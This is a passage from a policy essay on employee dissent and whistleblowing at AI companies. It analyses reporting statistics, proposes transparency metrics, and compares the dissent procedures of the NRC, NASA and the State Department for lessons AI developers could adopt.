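Anthropic has more figures on noncompliance reports than it publishes. Under the July 2026 version of its policy, it documents every report and updates its board on them each quarter, whether or not they were substantiated. It says it may give public notice of a substantiated report involving a material safety risk, but it does not promise to, and it has no rule requiring it to publish the total number of reports. Members of Congress have also had difficulty getting such information. A follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office about Anthropic's 2026 breaches lists the questions the company failed to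 answer fully, including whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it of the danger.

### Is it riskier to report internally?

Few figures are available from AI companies, so advice to their employees often relies on two statistics from finance. About 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers had first reported internally, and about 95% of retaliation cases involve people who had done so. Together, these figures seem to show that internal reporting is dangerous.

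AIWI cites the SEC's 2021 report to Congress for the claim that 75% of award recipients had first tried to resolve the matter within their organisations. People sometimes apply the figure to a broader group. On the podcast, Koch used a similar figure, "more than 70 percent", for everyone who goes to the SEC, most of whom never receive an award.

The origin of the 95% figure is less clear. In its article on Anthropic's policy, AIWI attributes it to retaliation cases documented by the SEC. Elsewhere AIWI has cited Kohn and colleagues for a similar figure, over 90%, but that one covers cases under federal whistleblower laws in general. The SEC would be a surprising source for such a figure, because employees usually bring retaliation claims themselves, and claims under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act start at the Labor Department.

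If both percentages described the same 1,000 whistleblowers, of whom 100 suffered retaliation, 750 would have reported internally first. Of those 750, 95 (12.7%) would have suffered retaliation, compared with five (2%) of the 250 who went straight to the SEC. The retaliation rate would then be about six times as high among those who reported internally first.

But the 75% describes people who won awards, while the 95% describes people who suffered retaliation, most of whom probably never won an award. Many employees report a problem to their manager and never contact the SEC, so they can be among the victims of retaliation but not among the SEC's award recipients. The relative risk depends heavily on what share of all whistleblowers report internally first, and nobody has a reliable figure for that.

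| Share of all whistleblowers who report internally first | Risk for internal reporters, relative to people who go straight outside |
|---|---|
| 75% | 6.3 times |
| 90% | 2.1 times |
| 95% | Equal |
| 98% | 0.4 times |

If 98% of whistleblowers report internally first, the same 95% figure would mean internal reporters are safer. An AI researcher therefore can't use these statistics to choose a reporting route.

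Internal reporting probably still carries some extra risk, because a manager can't punish someone for a report he doesn't know about. A confidential report to a regulator may stay secret for months, while a memo to a manager identifies its author immediately. Confidentiality offers less protection on a small team, where the manager may guess who contacted the regulator. Many people also report both internally and to a regulator, and it isn't always clear from a retaliation case which report provoked the employer.

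### Figures that companies could publish

AI companies could replace these statistics from elsewhere with their own. AIWI proposed most of the figures below as ways to show whether a reporting system works.

| Figure | What it would show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per 1,000 employees, with safety concerns and misconduct counted separately | Whether people use the channels | A low rate may mean few concerns or a lot of fear |
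| Share of reports that are anonymous | Whether people trust the company with their names | The share may fall because frightened people stop reporting |
| Outcomes: how many concerns the company rejected, escalated or ruled out of scope, and how many delayed or changed a decision | Whether objections have any effect | The company classifies its own decisions |
| Retaliation complaints and findings | Whether managers punish objectors openly | Victims may not complain, and the company investigates itself |
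| Objectors' roles, pay and employment two years later, compared with similar colleagues | Slower or subtler punishment | Objectors may leave by choice |
| Anonymous staff survey: who had a serious concern, and who reported it | How many concerns never become reports | Staff must trust the survey |

The survey would do the most to show whether a low count of reports means that few employees have concerns or that few report them. If 40 employees said they had had a serious safety concern and only two had reported it, the company could no longer present its two reports as a sign that all was well.

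Objectors' later careers would show whether protections for them work, including against quiet transfers and disappointing reviews, which rarely lead to formal complaints. But the samples would be small. Suppose 10 of 40 objectors (25%) leave within two years, compared with 15% of similar colleagues. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time even if objecting had no effect on anyone's career. Publishing results for a team with two objectors could also identify them. An independent auditor could solve both problems by combining several companies' records and releasing only the totals.

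Anthropic's policy requires it to share each final, unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees. Before the chief executive approves the report, the company could ask these employees in an anonymous survey whether they agree with its conclusion about the level of risk, and publish the percentage who don't. This would measure disagreement even if nobody had reported a concern. Some employees would be judging work outside their field, so the company should also publish the percentage for those who worked on the tests.

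## Records from nuclear regulation, spaceflight and diplomacy

Dissent procedures at AI companies are too new to have much of a record. Three American government bodies have used theirs for much longer: NASA, the State Department, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors. In all three, senior officials can overrule objectors but usually have to give them an answer.

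### Objecting before the NRC signs a document

At the NRC, several people normally have to agree to an official document before a manager signs it. An employee who disagrees with a draft can use the non-concurrence process, set out in a management directive (NRC, 2020). The process is open to the document's author and to anyone asked to contribute to it, review it or agree to it. She normally has to discuss the problem informally first. If that fails, she fills in a form with her reasons, the possible effect on the agency's work and her proposed alternative.

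The objector's supervisor reads the form and can join the objection. The senior manager above the person who will sign the document oversees the review and chooses a coordinator, who writes a summary of the issues for the objector to correct. If she has asked for a written evaluation, the coordinator also records what the agency did about her objection, or why it did nothing. The file then goes back to everyone who was asked to agree to the document, and those who have already agreed can change their minds.

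The manager normally can't sign until this process is finished. In the rare cases where a document can't wait, the manager must first consult the head of the NRC's Office of Enforcement, which runs the process. The process has no fixed time limit, but the agency tries to keep to the document's original schedule. The directive allows for some documents being late as a result and instructs managers not to hold the objector responsible.

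An objection can therefore delay a decision without blocking it. This is close to the fresh review favoured in the theory of decision rules, although the reviewer is the signer's boss and may want the document out just as much. Sending the objection to everyone involved also lets people with private doubts see that they have an ally.

The NRC keeps the form even if the objector is later persuaded. If she isn't persuaded and the document goes to the commissioners, the form must go with it. If the researcher with the virus memo had worked under these rules, her manager couldn't have told the decision-makers in one line that the team had "discussed" the threshold.

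### Reopening an NRC decision

Once the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has adopted a position, an employee or contractor can challenge it with a Differing Professional Opinion (DPO). The NRC (2023) sets a target for each stage of the DPO process.

| Stage | What happens | Target in business days |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | A programme manager checks that the written objection qualifies | 10 |
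| Rapid resolution | The objector and the decision-maker try to settle the matter | 10 |
| Appointment of a panel | The agency picks three experts as a rule, one of them from the objector's list | 10 |
| Panel report | The panel agrees a summary of the issues with her, investigates and makes recommendations | 75 |
| Decision | A senior manager decides and explains why in writing | 30 |
| Appeal | The agency's top staff official, or the commissioners themselves, give a final answer | 77 |

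The chair of an NRC panel usually comes from another office and can never be the objector's boss or boss's boss. As far as possible, the panel excludes anyone who helped form the disputed position. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns has no such exclusion. NRC panels are also told to disregard the objector's qualifications and possible motives, which helps someone with a reputation for always objecting.

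The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making* points out that the objector's nominee is always outnumbered on the panel. But a panel with a majority chosen by the objector would be no fairer, and one nominee is enough to ensure that at least one member takes her argument seriously.

The greater weakness is that the panel can only advise. The head of the office that produced the disputed document normally makes the decision and can reject the panel's findings. The directive doesn't automatically suspend the disputed position in the meantime, and the objector must still do any work that position requires of her. Senior officials are supposed to act sooner if a DPO seems to concern an immediate danger to the public.

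When a case closes, the NRC files the objection, the panel's report, the decision and any appeal together, and keeps them for 30 years. The objector can ask for the file to be made public, but management decides whether to release it.

Even a case that meets every target can last 227 business days, or about 45 weeks, including the 15 business days an objector has to appeal. In 2002, a review panel recommended a maximum of 120 days for a DPO, along with a right of appeal and steps to reduce fear of retaliation (panel slides, NRC 2002). The present target for the first decision alone is longer, at 135 business days.

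On 6 October 2008, an objector filed a differing professional opinion (DPO) about the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's plan for closing a long-running issue, the risk of debris clogging a reactor's emergency cooling system. NRC records show that the panel reported in March 2009 and that the decision came on 27 May, 233 days after the filing. An appeal followed. In a 2017 case, the responsible director took only 23 days to decide after receiving the panel's report, and the agency published the whole file 23 days later.

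The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank that promotes advanced reactors, wants the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to handle differing professional opinions (DPOs) faster and settle more of them without escalation. Early settlement is useful if the manager fixes the problem. But a case settled this way ends when the objector withdraws it, and a junior engineer meeting with a senior director may feel obliged to withdraw.

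### What NRC staff think of the procedures

Few people use either procedure. An NRC poster shows no more than 25 non-concurrences filed in any year from 2007 to 2019, when the agency employed roughly 3,000 to 4,000 people. So a right to delay documents did not bring the agency to a halt. The poster does not show how many filings changed a decision.

Fear may explain some of the low numbers. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* cites staff surveys in which only 15% of the workforce was willing to raise a safety concern through a differing professional opinion (DPO), and 53% said their colleagues wouldn't use non-concurrence. The share who said fear of reprisal would stop them from disclosing a suspected violation of law rose every year from 2010 to 2015, when it reached 13%. The group has long criticized the NRC, but the figures come from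 the agency's own employees.

The questions differ, so the answers can't be compared exactly. Still, if 13% are too afraid to report a crime and 85% wouldn't file a DPO, fear is probably not the only reason employees don't file. Some may expect to lose, or not want to spend six months on the paperwork. Others may not need the formal route, because staff can also raise a disagreement informally with their supervisors and colleagues, as *Chillin' at the NRC* (Lochbaum, 2015) explains.

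People who did object often said they were punished for it. In a 2013 internal survey, 75% of participants reported poor performance reviews after filing a formal objection, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). The agency receives few objections, so that percentage can't represent many people, and those with a grievance were probably more likely to answer. Some of the poor reviews might also have been deserved. But the NRC's rules specifically forbid managers to let an objection affect an appraisal, and the survey suggests that this ban did not reassure objectors.

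Outsiders know this much because the NRC is a public body. Its inspector general, a legally independent internal watchdog, examined the DPO programme in 2000 in its *Review of NRC’s Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program*, and later audited non-concurrence. The agency studied reprisals itself in 2018 but withheld some of the survey results. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* describes the group's formal appeal for their release. The NRC has since revised both directives, and each revision lists the 2018 study among its reasons.

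### Challenger and Columbia

Unheeded dissent has twice contributed to the deaths of a NASA crew. The evening before the space shuttle Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made its booster rockets, advised against launching. They feared that cold weather would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints, and wanted to wait for at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far. NASA managers on the conference call challenged their evidence, which was incomplete. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, and during it one of them told the head of engineering to put on his "management hat". The managers then reversed the recommendation over their engineers' objections. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died.

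Thiokol's objection to the launch had reached NASA, but the presidential commission on the Challenger accident found that the officials who made the final decision did not know that the company had first recommended against launching, or that its engineers were still opposed.

Thiokol's treatment of those who objected to the Challenger launch shows why outside pressure matters. After Allan McDonald, a manager who had opposed the launch, told the Rogers Commission what had happened, the company took away his responsibilities. It restored them after members of Congress protested.

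In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the left wing of another shuttle, Columbia, during launch. Engineers assessing the damage tried three times to get pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email protesting against the refusal but never sent it to the managers. The damaged wing failed as the shuttle returned to Earth, again killing a crew of seven.

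The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that managers had in effect required engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when they should have required proof that it was safe. The engineers could hardly prove it was unsafe without the pictures. Michael Roberto, a management scholar who studied the accident with two colleagues, found that NASA's culture made it hard for technical experts to dissent or pass on bad news. In *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, Roberto (2026) recalls their argument that leaders can actively play down threats when the evidence is ambiguous.

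The board recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every request to waive them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the schedule or budget. An engineer at such an authority can refuse a waiver without harming a project that she or her boss has to deliver. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, by contrast, is a co-founder with billions of dollars in the company's shares.

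### NASA's rule on formal dissent

NASA now has technical authorities for engineering, safety and crew health, whose funding doesn't depend on the programmes they check. Its programme-management rules also give individuals a right to dissent formally. Someone who disagrees with a decision can accept and support it, or ask higher management to review it.

If a dissenter at NASA asks for a review, she and the people she disagrees with write a joint document setting out the facts they agree on and each side's position, reasons and recommendations. They give it to the next level of management and notify the level above that. The manager's decision becomes part of the project's record, and the dissenter can appeal upwards as far as NASA's administrator. In an urgent case, both sides can present their arguments orally and write them down afterwards, so the process can fit into the days before a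 launch.

The rule is well designed to prevent another accident like Challenger. A manager would struggle to hide an objection from a superior who has already been notified of it, and the joint document requires both sides to separate facts from judgements. The rule is less useful to engineers like Rocha, who didn't send his email, because they have to ask for a formal dissent by name and give their reasons to the managers they are criticising.

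### The Starliner findings

In June 2024, Boeing's new Starliner spacecraft took two astronauts to the International Space Station and had thruster failures on the way. NASA's 311-page investigation of the flight, released in February 2026, identified hardware failures and problems with the programme's leadership, according to Central Florida Public Media (2026). Although nobody died, NASA put the flight in its most serious category of mishap, the same one as Challenger and Columbia, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026).

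According to SpaceQ's summary, people saw the leaders of both Boeing and NASA's Commercial Crew Program, which oversaw the flight, as too tolerant of risk and dismissive of dissenting views. NASA teams outside the programme felt shut out of critical decisions. Selective data sharing increased mistrust between NASA and Boeing. Roberto sees many of the difficulties that he and his colleagues found after the Columbia accident.

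These findings show that, more than 20 years after Columbia, staff with a formal right of dissent were still not convinced that leaders wanted to hear them. The findings describe how people felt, so they don't prove that any particular objection was sound. The programme's own staff, for their part, felt overwhelmed by outside input, and the investigation described chaotic meetings and unclear roles. An AI company could expect the same problems if it adds reviewers and reporting routes without deciding who answers whom.

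Yet the cautious side prevailed on the most important decision. NASA sent Starliner home empty and brought the astronauts back later on a SpaceX capsule, although Boeing maintained that its spacecraft could have carried them safely. It isn't clear how much formal dissent contributed, because the thruster failures were obvious and NASA had another spacecraft it could use. An AI company with only one new model to sell doesn't have such a convenient alternative.

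### The State Department's Dissent Channel

In 1970, US State Department employees signed a letter protesting against the American invasion of Cambodia, and President Nixon phoned a senior official in the middle of the night to demand that he fire them. They kept their jobs but came under intense pressure, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2023). In February 1971, the department told its officers that they could submit dissenting statements without fear of penalty.

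The first detailed instructions, issued that November, stressed that dissent should stay inside the department, at least initially. The head of the Open Forum, a staff discussion group, objected that nobody had to act on the dissent. The department then created the Dissent Channel in April 1972 and made the Secretary of State's Policy Planning Staff responsible for it, according to the American Foreign Service Association's *The State Department Dissent Channel*.

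A diplomat can use the State Department's Dissent Channel to send the department's leaders a message about a substantive question of foreign policy. Her supervisors, including her ambassador, can't stop or change it, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2011). The Policy Planning Staff has two working days to acknowledge the message and 30 to 60 working days to give a substantive reply, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017). The 1998 rules in the department's *Foreign Affairs Manual* exclude management complaints and reports of lawbreaking, which have their own routes. The channel is therefore for people who think a lawful policy is wrong, an objection that most whistleblower laws don't cover.

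The department keeps the messages and their authors' names confidential, which protects the authors from public attack but makes the channel hard to evaluate. *The Foreign Service Journal* wrote that some of the hundreds of messages sent over the decades had led to policy changes, immediately or eventually. The Congressional Research Service judged from the few public messages that they may rarely affect policy. Both assessments are probably biased, the first because a diplomats' association publishes the journal and the second because messages are more likely to leak when they have failed to change policy.

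In the most famous case, Archer Blood, the US consul general in Dhaka, and 20 of his staff protested in April 1971 against their government's silence about Pakistani atrocities in what is now Bangladesh. The Congressional Research Service counts this as a Dissent Channel message, although it predates the channel's official creation by a year. The Nixon administration kept its policy and recalled Blood from his post.

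A more recent case shows that the time allowed for a reply can be too long for an urgent warning. On 13 July 2021, 23 employees at the American embassy in Kabul warned that the Afghan government could soon collapse and urged faster evacuations. The city fell 33 days later, before the minimum reply period of 30 working days had passed. The State Department says its leaders read the message promptly and took it into account, but the rules did not require them to reply before the city fell. Leading members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee were allowed to read the message only in 2023, after the committee's chairman threatened to hold the Secretary of State in contempt.

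Retaliation is against the rules, but diplomats who dissent face other career risks. A 2016 essay in The Foreign Service Journal argued that dissent seems riskier when diplomats feel insecure, for instance because there are more applicants than jobs.

A less famous State Department rule may do more to get dissent heard before a decision. When two offices can't agree on a proposal, the office in charge must show the other's written dissent to the superior who will decide, and the dissenting office can also make its case to that superior directly. A diplomat who can persuade her own office therefore has a better chance of being heard before the decision than one who writes alone.

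### The three protections compared

The ratings use the same scale as the earlier table of company policies.

| Procedure | Person | Record | Decision | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC non-concurrence | Moderate: bans reprisals, but objectors report poor reviews | Strong: the form stays on file and goes to the commissioners with the document | Moderate: normally delays the signature | Follows the document's schedule |
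| NRC Differing Professional Opinion | Moderate, for the same reason | Strong: the agency keeps the file for 30 years | Moderate: can reopen a position but doesn't suspend it | 135 business days, plus 77 for an appeal |
| NASA formal dissent | Moderate: a right to dissent, but Starliner staff saw leaders as dismissive | Strong: a joint document enters the project record | Moderate: goes up to the administrator if necessary | No fixed limit; oral in urgent cases |
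| Dissent Channel | Moderate: bans retaliation and protects names | Moderate: reaches senior officials, but stays secret | Weak: guarantees only a reply | 30 to 60 working days |

All four procedures preserve the record of an objection better than any published AI company policy does, but none gives the objector a veto. They protect the objector from retaliation no better than OpenAI's policy does, because it is hard to convince people that a ban on retaliation will be honored, even though the ban itself is easy to write.

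### What AI companies could copy

Non-concurrence would suit a decision to release a model. The virus researcher could object on a form as soon as she saw the draft report on the model's capabilities. Someone senior to her manager would have to answer her before the safety board sent its recommendation to the leadership, and the recommendation would include her objection in her own words. The company could allow two days for the objection and three for the answer. The NRC's experience suggests that the number of objections would be manageable, though fear probably keeps some NRC staff from objecting.

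The DPO process is much too slow for objections to a release. Amodei called a delay of about six weeks substantial, and the NRC allows two weeks just to screen an objection. The process is a better model for challenging the rules themselves, such as OpenAI's definition of "meaningful counterfactual assistance", but a company would still need to shorten it. Anthropic has published eight versions of its safety framework in about three years, so a six-month review could end after the company has already replaced the disputed text.

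Companies could copy some details with very little effort or expense. They could let the objector correct the summary of her argument and nominate one reviewer, exclude anyone who made the original decision from the review, and tell reviewers to ignore her motives. Those changes would have helped in several of the disputes at OpenAI, whether or not the objections were right.

### Where the comparison fails

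The NRC doesn't sell reactors, so if it accepts an objection and refuses a licence, another organisation loses the revenue. An AI company reviews its own product, which makes it more like Thiokol and Boeing than the NRC or the State Department. David Robinson's proposal that AI companies learn from nuclear plants has the same problem, since a regulator has the power to shut a plant down.

The government bodies also answer to people who can demand evidence. Congress helped protect McDonald and eventually obtained the Kabul message. NASASpaceflight (2026) reported that, after Starliner, NASA's administrator told staff that the agency's independent safety panel would brief Congress and that the public would get the investigation's report. Freedom-of-information law lets outsiders request the NRC's files and appeal when it refuses. Members of Congress can write to an AI company, as they did after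 the OpenAI dismissals and the Anthropic breaches, but the company is much freer not to answer their questions.

That accountability can also work against safety. In 2025, a presidential order required the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months, according to POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026). A DPO that ran to its final appeal would take more than half of that time. The same year, the White House dismissed a commissioner whose term had four years left, according to Stein's *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate*. NRC engineers have the same right to object as before, but the commissioners who might hear their appeals now have more reason to worry about their own jobs.

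Nuclear engineers have more settled standards than AI developers. An NRC panel can compare an objection with detailed regulations, equipment tests and decades of operating data. Reviewers at an AI company may have only a few weeks of results and a threshold that depends on the word "meaningful". When the evidence is this limited and the threshold this vague, the decision will often depend on which side has the burden of proof, as it did before both shuttle accidents. An AI company could assign that burden in advance. An objector would have to describe a specific, credible way the model could cause a catastrophe, and the team that wanted to release the model would then have to show with evidence that the safeguards prevent it.
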